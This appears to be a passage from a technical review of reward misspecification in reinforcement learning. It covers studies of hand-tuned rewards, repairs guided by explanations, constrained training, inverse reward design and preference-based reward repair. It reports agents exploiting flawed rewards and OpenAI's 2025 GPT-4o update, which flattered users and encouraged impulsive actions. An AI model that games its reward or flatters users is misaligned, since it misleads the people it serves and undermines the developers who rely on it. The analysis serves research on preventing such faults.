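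So a strong model can still write rewards that agents exploit. The study did not vary the model that wrote the rewards, so it remains unclear whether stronger models make the problem worse. Its suggestion that better automated design will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour is a hypothesis.

### How experts tune rewards by hand

People make similar mistakes in much simpler tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people with research or advanced course experience in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on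 which it was not hungry. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Sixteen participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed to solve the task in at least one layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% worked when food and water were in opposite corners. A developer who tested only the easier layouts would have missed many of these failures.

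The main cause was that many participants did not consider how rewards add up. Most (83%) ranked the four situations by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it best for the agent to stay at the water and drink forever. Another recognised this danger but still gave the same situation 0.5, and the agent stayed hungry when the food was far away.

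Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with one learning algorithm or its settings but badly with others. They retrained three standard algorithms on every reward a participant had tried. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them had rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

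That 68% may be too high. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if any earlier attempt beat it by 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms, which is only four steps per episode over 5,000 training episodes. They also did not check whether the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so some participants may have chosen badly rather than overfitted.

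Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a standard algorithm did with each, first with a discount of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Both rankings used performance throughout training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final behaviour. Still, a developer who changes the algorithm or the discount should repeat the acceptance test, even if the weights stay the same.

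More adjustments don't guarantee a good reward. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander without training an agent. For each pair of landing videos, participants could see whether their weights gave a higher return to the one an expert preferred. Six also saw an alignment score, from −1 to 1, that measures how well the weights reproduce the expert's preferences. These six made 44 adjustments on average, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time. The five who did not see the score made 50 adjustments on average, and their agents succeeded 20% of the time. The standard error for this group was also 20 percentage points, which with five people means that one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four's almost never.

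The groups were very small, but the alignment score is an easy check to run before training. A developer could keep a file of paired trips that the operator has already judged and count how many pairs each new set of weights ranks correctly.

### How repeated edits fit the reward to the tests

Any test loses value if the developer keeps using it to choose the next edit. As with the short runs in Li's satellite study, the best of several results can look like a gain by chance alone. The developer may then keep an edit that improved nothing and build the next one on it.

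As a precaution, developers usually choose between edits using one set of scenarios and reserve another for the final test. If the robot fails the final test and the developer uses the result to edit the weights again, those scenarios are no longer unseen, and the next version needs new ones. The same applies to the file of paired trips.

Repeated edits can also shift an exploit from one reward term to another. Suppose the robot frightens people by passing quickly at 60 centimetres, just beyond the distance that counts as a close pass. According to the explanation, it does this to earn the progress reward, so the developer lowers that weight. The robot still hurries, because finishing sooner leaves time for another delivery, and the new explanation points to the delivery reward. When the developer lowers that weight too, the robot coasts downhill past pedestrians, and a third explanation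 points to saving energy. All three explanations may be accurate, but the reward has no penalty for frightening people, so each edit removes only one incentive to do so.

Automated editing has produced better scores without bringing the reward closer to the benchmark's reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from later rounds, probably because the language models mostly adjusted coefficients in weighted sums. On ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each written reward and the benchmark's, with a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. This alone doesn't prove overfitting, since an agent can learn the same task from a different reward, and rewards closer to the benchmark's did not produce better scores.

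Further rounds helped with some difficult tasks. When the researchers limited one method to 16 candidate rewards, writing all of them in a single round gave the worst results on three of the ten tasks. But in a separate comparison across nine tasks, feedback about each reward component had no clear benefit. This feedback is close to what a developer gets from reward decomposition. The result is for language models, so it does not settle whether such explanations help human designers, which Booth and colleagues propose testing.

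### When to stop editing

The developer should set a limit on the number of edits before making the first one. Some patterns are a reason to stop before reaching that limit.

Repeated edits can move a weight back and forth. Suppose the developer sets the near-miss weight to 1.1, the operator complains about near-misses, and the developer raises it to 1.3. The operator then complains about lost deliveries, and the developer lowers it to 1.1 again. These edits switch the robot between the market and the side streets. The operator may want it to drive slowly through the market, but no weight makes it do that, so smaller steps around 1.2 will not help.

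Edits can also cancel each other out without any weight returning to its old value. After raising the near-miss weight from 1 to 2, a developer might try to recover the lost deliveries by also raising the delivery weight from 1 to 2. The ratio between the two weights is then the same as at the start, and a well-trained robot will go back to the market. The cancellation is easier to notice if the record lists the ratios between weights as well as the weights.

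A third warning sign is a fix that works for only one seed. If one of five retrained robots moves to the side streets and the other four stay in the market, the average falls from 4 near-misses to 3.5, which could be mistaken for a modest improvement in all five. The new weight may be too close to the point where the best policy changes, or training may be failing to find the side streets. Using the one good robot might be acceptable if it passes every test, but the developer can't rely on the same weights to produce another.

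The developer should also stop if the same complaint keeps returning while the explanation points to a different term each time, or if the written predictions keep turning out wrong. They should then go back to the last version that passed the acceptance test and look for a missing term, a faulty measurement or a problem in training before changing the weights again.

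## What published repairs achieved

Four published cases include both a diagnosis of an agent's unwanted behaviour and a fix. Three come from research on explaining agents that manage mobile or computer networks, and the fourth comes from OpenAI. Several of the fixes did not change any reward weights, so a large gain in one of those cases may be little evidence about reweighting.

### An antenna controller

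Terra and colleagues applied BEERL, their method of explaining decisions by reward term, to an agent that sets the tilt of mobile-phone antennas and to two simulated tasks, Lunar Lander and cartpole. Tilting an antenna up extends its reach but increases interference with neighbouring masts. According to their abstract, the researchers used the explanations to find biases among the reward terms, then adjusted the weights to address them.

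The abstract gives this result for the experiments as a whole, with no figures for what improved or what got worse. One reviewer asked Terra and colleagues to add key quantitative data to the abstract so that readers could quickly judge the method's performance, according to the journal's published review record, but the published version still has none. The abstract is therefore evidence that someone made this kind of repair, but it can't be used to estimate the benefit or to compare the repair with ordinary tuning.

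*Explaining Operation of a Neural Network* (2025), a patent application for a very similar method, describes the diagnosis in more detail. Its antenna agent has four reward terms: average signal quality, traffic quality, average throughput (the rate at which data gets through) and a weighted bitrate. Signal quality and weighted bitrate contributed least to the total reward, which could mean that their weights were low or that the network had not learned to predict them.

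The method measures how strongly each input affects each term before and after weighting. Before weighting, one of the most important inputs affected the weighted bitrate term about as much as the traffic quality term, and another affected weighted bitrate slightly more. Traffic quality moved ahead only after the weights were applied, because its weight was 30. The application concludes that the weights, not the training, kept the other terms' contributions small. This is useful to a developer, but a network can respond to the right inputs and still predict the wrong values. The application reports no new weights and no comparison of results before and after a change in weights. It also doesn't show that 30 was too high, since an operator may want traffic quality to dominate.

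The same document proposes a score for how well an explanation matches what the developer expected. The developer first fills in a table of relevances Nᵢⱼ, from 0 to 1, for how much input i should matter to term j. If Mᵢⱼ is the measured contribution of that input to that term, the term's focus value is

Fⱼ = Σᵢ MᵢⱼNᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ.

A weighted mean then combines the terms, using the reward weights Rⱼ:

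W = Σⱼ FⱼRⱼ / Σⱼ Rⱼ.

A developer should not use W to judge a repair. If two terms have focus values of 0.9 and 0.6, W is 0.75 with equal weights. Tripling the first term's weight raises W to 0.825 before the agent has learned anything new.

### A routing agent with new weights

*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions* (Murcia, Caicedo and colleagues, 2025) reports much fuller results for RSIR, an agent that chooses paths for traffic through a computer network. Its reward is the sum of three penalties, for scarce bandwidth, delay and lost data packets, which the agent tries to minimize. The original version weighted all three equally.

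The repair procedure eXplaNet explains a surrogate instead of the agent. The researchers ran the agent on an emulated copy of a European research network with 23 nodes and 37 links, under 16 traffic patterns from different times of day, and collected its Q-values. They then trained four surrogate models to predict those values from the links' bandwidth, delay and packet loss. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most accurate and accounted for 91% of the variance. SHAP and two other feature-attribution methods ranked bandwidth as the most influential input, followed by delay and then packet loss.

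Murcia and colleagues next ran repeated experiments with weights that roughly followed this ranking and kept the two sets that performed best. One gave 0.6 to bandwidth, 0.3 to delay and 0.1 to packet loss. The other used 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which removes packet loss from the reward. The table compares each with the original agent.

| Measure | Weights 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | Weights 0.65 / 0.35 / 0 |
|---|---|---|
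| Route length | Shorter in all 16 patterns, by up to 8.66% | Shorter in all 16 patterns, by up to 7.28% |
| Delay, heavy traffic | 19% lower | 13% lower |
| Delay, light traffic | Higher | Higher |
| Throughput | Higher in 14 patterns, by up to 1.67% | Higher in 7 patterns, by up to 1.44% |
| Packet loss | Lower in 3 patterns, by up to 64% | Lower in 9 patterns, by up to 69% |

The new weights clearly reduced delay in the busy hours, from 5 am to 1 pm. In light traffic, the original agent's delay was up to about 19% lower than the reweighted agent's. The throughput gains were tiny.

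Murcia and colleagues attribute the pattern to congestion. When links are nearly full, they cause most of the delay and loss, so looking for spare capacity helps. When traffic is light, every link has spare capacity, and the new agents may take an extra hop to reach capacity they don't need. The explanation for heavy traffic is plausible, but the one for light traffic is hard to reconcile with their finding that the new agents took shorter routes in all 16 patterns.

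The packet-loss results are also surprising. The two new sets of weights have almost the same ratio of bandwidth to delay (2 and 1.86), so they differ mainly in the weight on packet loss. Yet the agent with no weight on loss had lower packet loss than the original in 9 patterns, while the agent with a weight of 0.1 did so in only 3. If both agents were optimal, removing the penalty on packet loss should not reduce it. One possible explanation is that the reward uses the loss already recorded on each link, while the agent's choices shift traffic and cause losses elsewhere. Bandwidth may then predict future loss better than past loss does. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the result.

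### Whether the explanation found the weights

Murcia and colleagues say their experiments validated the guidance from the explanation. But they compared the best two results of a search with a single untuned setting, so the agent might have improved just as much without any explanation. If three weights add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, there are only 66 combinations, including 0.6/0.3/0.1, so a plain grid search would have found it. A fair control would give a grid search the same number of trials as the search guided by the explanation, but the researchers don't report how many weightings they tried. They also appear to have chosen and evaluated the weights on the same 16 traffic patterns.

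Murcia and colleagues report that explanations from the two linear surrogates, which were less accurate, led to worse routing. This comparison is close to a control and would be some evidence that the quality of an explanation matters, but they give no figures for it. The reported accuracies of the surrogates are also inconsistent. On any one test set, a model's mean squared error equals (1 − R²) times the variance of the data, where R² is the share of variance that the model accounts for. XGBoost's R² of 0.91 and error of 225.39 imply a variance of about 2,500, while the 0.87 and 641.78 reported for another surrogate, a random forest, imply about 4,900. Either the researchers tested the models on different data or one of the numbers is wrong.

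A deeper problem is that the surrogate learned from Q-values produced by the equal-weight reward. With equal weights, the terms that affect those values most are mainly the ones that vary most from link to link. Suppose the three costs typically vary by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their influences are then 3:2:1, and a developer who sets the weights in proportion gets 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Multiplying these weights by the variation gives new influences of 9:4:1. A second round would set the weights to 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and further rounds would put nearly all the weight on bandwidth.

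The rule reinforces whatever already dominates and has no natural stopping point, which is another reason not to treat influence as a recommended weight.

Since each reward suits different traffic, Murcia and colleagues propose adjusting the weights automatically as conditions change. Li's satellite scheduler did badly under some schemes of that kind, which is a reason for caution. An operator could instead train two agents with fixed weights and switch from one to the other when traffic becomes heavy.

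### Gains that did not come from the reward

Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) study three more network agents with *SIA*, a system for explaining agents that use forecasts. SIA turns each measurement into a short label, such as "throughput has risen to a high level and should soon drop". For each label, it records which actions the agent took and the average reward that followed. The abstract reports that SIA uncovered biases in reward design, among other problems. It also reports gains of 9% and 25% from fixes based on SIA's insights, though neither gain came from changing a reward.

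| Agent | What changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | The inputs and the forecaster | 9.0% higher bitrate, 3.4% higher reward |
| Scheduler for a base station | Some actions, after the agent had chosen them | 12.0% higher reward |
| Sharing out network capacity | Some actions, after the agent had chosen them | 25.7% higher reward |

One version of the streaming agent received eight bandwidth values (three past, one current and four forecast) and eight throughput values (seven past and one current). Jabbari and colleagues measured how much each value revealed about the agent's choice. The most informative bandwidth values were the forecasts one and two steps ahead, and the most informative throughput value was the one from two steps earlier.

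The bandwidth forecast two steps ahead and the throughput value from two steps earlier are both sixth in their lists. The agent seems to have learned which position to rely on without learning what time it represented. Jabbari and colleagues therefore gave bandwidth, throughput and delay the same layout: seven past values, the current value and four forecasts. They now had to forecast all three quantities instead of only bandwidth, so they also switched to a different forecasting model.

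The 9% gain in bitrate is relative to an agent with no forecasts. The earlier forecasting agent had already gained 1.8%, so the redesign raised the bitrate by about 7% (1.09/1.018) and the reward by about 1.7%. Part of this improvement may come from the additional forecasts or the new forecasting model. A control that changed only the layout would have isolated the layout's effect.

The reward rose by only 3.4% while bitrate rose by 9%, which suggests that the penalties for stalling or quality changes grew. If those penalties had stayed the same and the quality term is proportional to bitrate, the reward would have risen by at least 9%. The comparison includes only reward and bitrate, so it does not show whether viewers saw more stalling.

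### A fairness term that stopped responding

The reward fault that Jabbari and colleagues found was in the base-station scheduler, which decides which of seven users to serve at each step. Half of its reward came from the amount of data sent and half from Jain's fairness index, which equals 1 when every user has received the same amount. If xᵢ is the amount for user i and there are n users, the index is

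(Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ xᵢ²).

The agent calculated the fairness index from all the data sent since the start. If each of the seven users has received 10 units and the scheduler gives one of them another 10, the index falls from 1 to about 0.914. If each has already received 1,000 units, the same extra 10 lowers it by only about 0.00001. By then a single decision barely changes the fairness term, so the agent ends up pursuing throughput. Jabbari and colleagues blame this for decisions that caused interference between users. In the 17% of time steps when several groups of users were present, the agent took resources away from the group with the best signal 72% of the time.

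A larger weight would be a poor repair here. In the example, the same decision affects the index about 7,000 times less later on, so no single weight could make fairness matter equally throughout. The term needs to measure fairness over a shorter period, such as by using only the data sent in the last 100 steps. An explanation that showed only that fairness had little influence might have led a developer to raise its weight, whereas this diagnosis points to how the term measures fairness.

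The formula supports the diagnosis more strongly than the recorded rewards do. Giving all resources to the group with the best signal earned an average of 0.73, while giving it 85% earned 0.80. But the scheduler can only share resources when other groups are present, so the two averages come from different situations and do not show what the agent would have earned by choosing differently in the same situation.

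Jabbari and colleagues applied a module that can replace the scheduler's action just before it takes effect. They report no corrected reward for the scheduler. The module compares the current situation with the forecast and looks up which action has earned the highest average reward in similar cases. It overrides the agent if that average is higher by more than a set threshold of 3%. This raised the scheduler's reward by 12.0%, but they had found the fairness half of that reward to be faulty, so the gain doesn't show that the scheduler became fairer or caused less interference.

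The same module produced the 25.7% gain for an agent that divides a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of traffic. Retraining that agent was impractical because it had so many possible actions, so a fix that needs no training is valuable. In the same test, an older explanation tool, EXPLORA, gained only 1.8%. But the agent had no forecasts of its own, and the module supplied them, which could raise the score even if every reward weight was right.

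### User feedback in ChatGPT

Language models expose many more people to the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

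OpenAI found the fault without an explanation tool. Users complained after the release, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI then worked backwards through what it had changed. In a passage in Willison's *2nd May 2025* (2025), from a software developer's blog, the company lists several changes covering user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

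This can happen without anyone lowering the main signal's weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if a developer adds user approval with a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.05 to 1.00. The main signal still has a weight of 1, but training now reinforces the flattering answer over the frank one. Any approval weight above 0.4 reverses the order.

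OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. In the same example, suppose three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.08. With any one of them, the frank answer still leads by 0.12, so the change would pass a test that checked only which answer won. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Testing each change separately would miss this, so the developer also has to test the final combination.

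OpenAI did test the combined update before release. DeepLearning.AI's report describes several reasons why the tests failed to stop it:

- The company's offline evaluations, which it runs before users see a model, did not catch the problem.
- Human testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. Some of them felt that the model was slightly "off".
- In A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions, the new version did well. This persuaded the company to release it.

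Like the new reward signal, the A/B tests relied on what users liked. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then appears as an improvement in tests of user approval. The testers' unease came from informal trials that did not depend on user approval. OpenAI calls these trials "vibe checks" and uses them to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. The trials revealed a hint of the problem, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user data.

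OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. Returning to the earlier version was the quickest way to stop the behaviour, but it also undid the update's other changes. Nobody could tell from the rollback how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings signal. Finding out would take a separate training run of the same update with that signal removed or given a lower weight.

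OpenAI's longer-term plan went beyond restoring the old balance. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's initial account of the episode, says that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Before it could raise that weight, OpenAI would need data on whether users are still satisfied months later, because a thumbs-up on a single answer does not measure this.

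### Evidence for reweighting with explanations

Of these cases, only the routing agent comes with new weights and figures for both what improved and what got worse. Patel and colleagues, who explained a streaming agent with CrystalBox, reported its new stalling weights but not how much the video then stalled. Both cases support the claim that changing a weight can change a trained system's behaviour in the direction a developer wants, but neither shows that an explanation leads to better weights than a search without one, or to equally good weights in fewer training runs.

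The evidence is probably biased towards successful repairs as well. The network studies were also presenting the explanation methods they tested, so there was little reason to publish a repair that failed. The ChatGPT update is different because millions of people were using the model and the failure was public. It is good evidence, at least by OpenAI's own account, that adding a reward signal can upset a balance that had worked. It provides little evidence about repair by reweighting, since OpenAI's immediate fix was to bring back the old model.

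The better-supported use of explanations in these cases is to show that the weights are not the problem. A developer who saw only the streaming agent's poor bitrate choices might have spent weeks adjusting its penalties, when the likely fault was the layout of its inputs. The scheduler's explanation pointed to a fairness term that no fixed weight could repair. The benefit is still uncertain, because the streaming fix changed several things at once and nobody reported testing a corrected fairness term.

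An experiment could measure the benefit of the explanation. Researchers would start with a reward they treat as correct, change one weight without telling the participants which, and train an agent on the result. One group of developers would see component values for the agent's decisions, another would see only the total for each reward term, and an automatic search would adjust the weights with no explanation. Each would get ten training runs. The researchers could score every repaired agent on the original reward and count how many runs each group needed. Some agents should have a fault outside the weights, such as a missing input, so that the researchers can see which developers notice that reweighting won't help.

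## When the objective needs more than new weights

Adjusting weights, whether by hand or with an automatic search, only changes how much each existing term counts in the reward. If residents complain about noise and no term covers noise, the reward will leave it out whatever the weights are. New weights also can't correct a sensor that fails to detect half of the near-misses, or keep near-misses within an agreed limit. Fixing these problems requires information that weights don't contain, and researchers have developed different methods to supply it.

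| Fault | Method | What people have to supply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome has to stay within a limit | Constrained training | The limit | The term measures the outcome correctly, and some policy meets the limit |
| The agent works in places the designer did not consider | Inverse reward design | The written reward and a model of the place it was meant for | The reward produces good behaviour in that place |
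| The reward overrates particular steps | Preference-based repair | Choices between pairs of trips, and a second policy for comparison | The state shows what makes those steps bad |
| The reward ignores something a user can point to | Feedback through explanations | Marked trips or ranked explanations | The reason is among the agent's inputs or actions |
| The reward is a neural network without named terms | Unlearning training data | Labels for bad answers | Misleading training data caused them |

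### Setting a limit instead of a weight

An operator may know that the town will accept 2.5 near-misses per shift without knowing what a near-miss is worth in deliveries. In constrained training, the developer enters the limit itself. With G(π) for deliveries, N(π) for near-misses and d for the limit, the task is to

maximise G(π) subject to N(π) ≤ d.

The usual methods combine the two parts into one quantity, called the Lagrangian:

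L(π, λ) = G(π) − λ[N(π) − d].

The multiplier λ acts as the weight on near-misses, but the algorithm sets it. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe how. The agent trains on the current λ as it would on any weighted reward. The algorithm then changes λ by a step size η times the amount by which the agent missed the limit:

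λ ← max(0, λ + η[N(π) − d]).

Too many near-misses raise the penalty. If there are fewer than the limit allows, the penalty falls and training can concentrate on deliveries.

The delivery robot switches from policy A (10 deliveries, 4 near-misses) to policy B (7 deliveries, 1.5 near-misses) at a weight of λ = 1.2. With a limit of 2.5 near-misses per shift and η = 0.1, a shift under A raises λ by 0.15 and a shift under B lowers it by 0.1. Suppose the robot always follows the best policy for the current λ. Starting from λ = 1.22, it follows B, A, B, A, B, and λ goes to 1.12, 1.27, 1.17, 1.32 and back to 1.22. Over those five shifts, the robot averages 8.2 deliveries and 2.5 near-misses.

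This is the 40/60 mixture of A and B that no fixed weight reliably selects, and it beats driving slowly through the market (policy D) by 0.2 deliveries. No policy within the limit does better. At λ = 1.2, the Lagrangian is 8.2 for A and B, 8 for D and 3 for staying parked. A policy within the limit never averages more deliveries than its Lagrangian, so none can average more than 8.2.

The multiplier also shows how much the limit reduces deliveries. Near a limit of 2.5, each extra near-miss allowed per shift adds 1.2 deliveries, so a limit of 3 would give 8.8 deliveries. With a limit of 1, λ would settle around 4.67 and the robot would stay parked on a third of its shifts, which may lead the operator to reconsider the limit.

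### Multipliers that never settle

If the developer stops the updates and keeps the last λ, the robot goes back to following A or B alone. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem is general. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can return or stay. Flipping a coin at every step solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

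No weights reliably produce that behaviour. Suppose time at the base has a weight of 1 and time at either site has a weight of w. If w is above 1, the agent stays at a site forever. If w is below 1, it returns to the base after every visit, so it spends half its time there and less than a third at at least one site. If w is exactly 1, every policy gets the same reward. Giving the sites different weights only makes the agent neglect one of them.

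Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multiplier λ after training, while the agent works. The policy takes λ as an input, much like the networks that learn behaviour for every weight. They prove that the agent then meets its limits in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B bounds how far any single step can be from the limit. If each of the robot's shifts counts as one step and B is 2.5, the shortfall is at most 0.1 × 2.5²/2, or about 0.31 deliveries per shift.

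The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that the measurements are unbiased, and that the agent has the best policy for each multiplier. A trained network may not meet the last condition. The robot would also have to count its near-misses reliably for as long as it operates, whereas with a fixed weight it needs that count only during training.

Some limits don't need a mixture. With a limit of 1.5, λ rises from 0 in steps of 0.25 and stops at 1.25, because B meets the limit exactly. The developer can then use an ordinary weight, preferably one further from the switch to A, such as 3.2.

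### Limits in practice

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to meet several requirements by choosing reward weights. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When they included only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it and many were also good at reaching the goal. When they added the lava requirement, 2 of 49 runs produced a good policy that met both. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs produced a good policy that met them all.

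The grid was coarse, so suitable weights may have existed between its points, and a search guided by earlier runs might have found them. But an engineer with three requirements is unlikely to have the budget for even this grid.

A limit on an unfamiliar total can be as hard to guess as a weight. Roy and colleagues avoid this by using costs that equal 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on the behaviour, so a designer can limit time on lava to 1%. They also found that when the agent takes a long time to discover a behaviour, the behaviour's multiplier can grow so large that training becomes unstable, so they scale the multipliers and the main task's weight to add up to 1. When many limits leave almost no weight for the main task, they also require success at that task.

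During training, λ and the agent's costs can also oscillate. To reduce this, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances in training and compensates for them. The paper reports less oscillation than with earlier methods, though only in simulation.

These methods limit averages, so they still allow the mixture's shifts with 4 near-misses. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also covers stricter limits, such as on how often a shift may exceed a given number of near-misses, or on the average over the worst shifts. Its method adds the running count to the state and penalises runs that exceed the limit. The robot can therefore slow down for the rest of a shift once the count reaches two. If the robot must never do something, a device outside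 the policy, such as a speed limiter, is still the better protection.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) removes the ordinary reward and expresses the whole task as constraints. This suits a designer who knows what is acceptable on every measure, but it gives the agent no reason to do better than that. If the robot must make at least 7 deliveries with at most 2 near-misses, B qualifies. Following A on one shift in five and B on the rest also qualifies and gives 7.6 deliveries, but under these constraints the agent has no reason to prefer it to B.

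### Treating the written reward as evidence

For rewards that fail outside the setting they were written for, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design, which treats the written weights as evidence about the intended ones. They assume that a designer tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour, by the intended standard, in the setting the designer has in mind. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w for the intended ones, the probability of writing w̃ is

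P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·F(w̃)).

F(w̃) is the list of term totals that an agent trained on w̃ would reach in that setting, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each set of intended weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·F(w̃)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

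Suppose intended near-miss weights of 0.5, 3 and 5 seemed equally likely before the developer wrote a weight of 3, which leads to B. Let β be 1, and suppose the developer could have written a reward that leads to A, one that leads to B, or one that keeps the robot parked. If the intended weight is 0.5, the three resulting policies are truly worth 8, 6.25 and 0, so the chance of writing the reward for B is e^6.25/(e^8 + e^6.25 + e^0), or about 0.15. That chance is 0.91 if the intended weight is 3 and 0.38 if it is 5. Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 10%, 64% and 26% for the intended weights. A written weight of 2 would have given the same result, because it also leads to B.

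The method is most useful for things that never came up during design. If the first district had no cycle lanes, the robot would have behaved the same there whatever the penalty for driving in one, so the absence of a penalty is no evidence that the developer doesn't mind. Suppose the robot moves to a district where a short cut along a cycle lane scores 10 and a detour scores 7, and penalties of 0, 1 and 5 for using the lane are equally likely. With the average penalty of 2, the short cut scores 8, so the robot still takes it. Because averaging ignores the uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst plausible weights instead. The penalty is then 5, which lowers the short cut's score to 5, and the robot takes the detour.

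They tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for maps with dirt, grass and a target, and the agent then faced maps where 5% of the squares were lava. When the agent had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, whereas an agent that took the reward literally often did not. A harder version replaced the indicators with 50 raw measurements per square. The method still helped, but much less when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to infer a weighted sum of the raw measurements from behaviour planned on those labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements.

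Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because shifting the zero point of a measurement can change which option looks worst. In an early test, comparing each route with typical behaviour from the original setting worked best. If each route is compared with the starting position instead, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

A cautious agent can also miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their agent would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. They also assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features the agent can measure, and that designers' errors are random. Real errors may not be random, since many participants in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake of ignoring how rewards add up.

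Asking the designer could replace some of this caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference and has a person repeatedly choose between reward functions. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, object that this requires the user to know every reward component and understand how it affects the agent. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a cautious policy as one where the agent prefers actions whose reward has low variance across the plausible weights.

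### Correcting particular steps from preferences

If the reward is wrong about specific steps, a person who can't say what is missing may still be able to say which of two trips was better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such choices in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g, which depends on the state, the action and the next state:

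repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′).

The correction is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the developer trains a policy on the current reward and collects trips from that policy and from a reference policy, such as a simple heuristic or an earlier version of the agent. A person then chooses the better trip in each pair, and the developer trains the correction on all the choices so far.

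For example, the robot on the side streets woke residents, but the reward had no term for complaints. At a near-miss weight of 1.5, the written reward gives B 4.75 and D 4.25, although the operator would choose D. PBRR uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which a trip is more likely to be preferred the more its return exceeds the other trip's. B's return is 0.5 higher than D's, which gives B a 62% chance of being preferred. To match the operator's choices, the correction has to lower the return for B, raise it for D, or both.

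The method settles this with a loss in three parts, which training makes as small as possible:

- The first part is large when the repaired reward fails to predict people's choices.
- The second penalises any correction to pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly.
- The third applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly, and penalises a correction to the preferred trip.

The correction therefore mostly lowers the reward for the rejected trip, here the drive through the side streets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too highly. They reduce the second and third parts over successive rounds, so the correction can still raise a reward that is too low.

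They tested PBRR on four faulty rewards from the benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used. Reweighting cannot fix several of these faults. The pandemic reward had no term for the political cost of lockdowns, and the traffic reward measured average speed instead of traffic flow. In a grid where an agent waters tomatoes, standing on a sprinkler made dry plants look watered.

In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each competing method in at least one round. After the first round of preferences, no competing method was significantly better than PBRR in any task. These methods included learning a reward from preferences alone and correcting the written reward with a standard loss. PBRR's policies also outperformed the reference policies, and PBRR still matched or beat the other methods when the reference policy was an untrained network.

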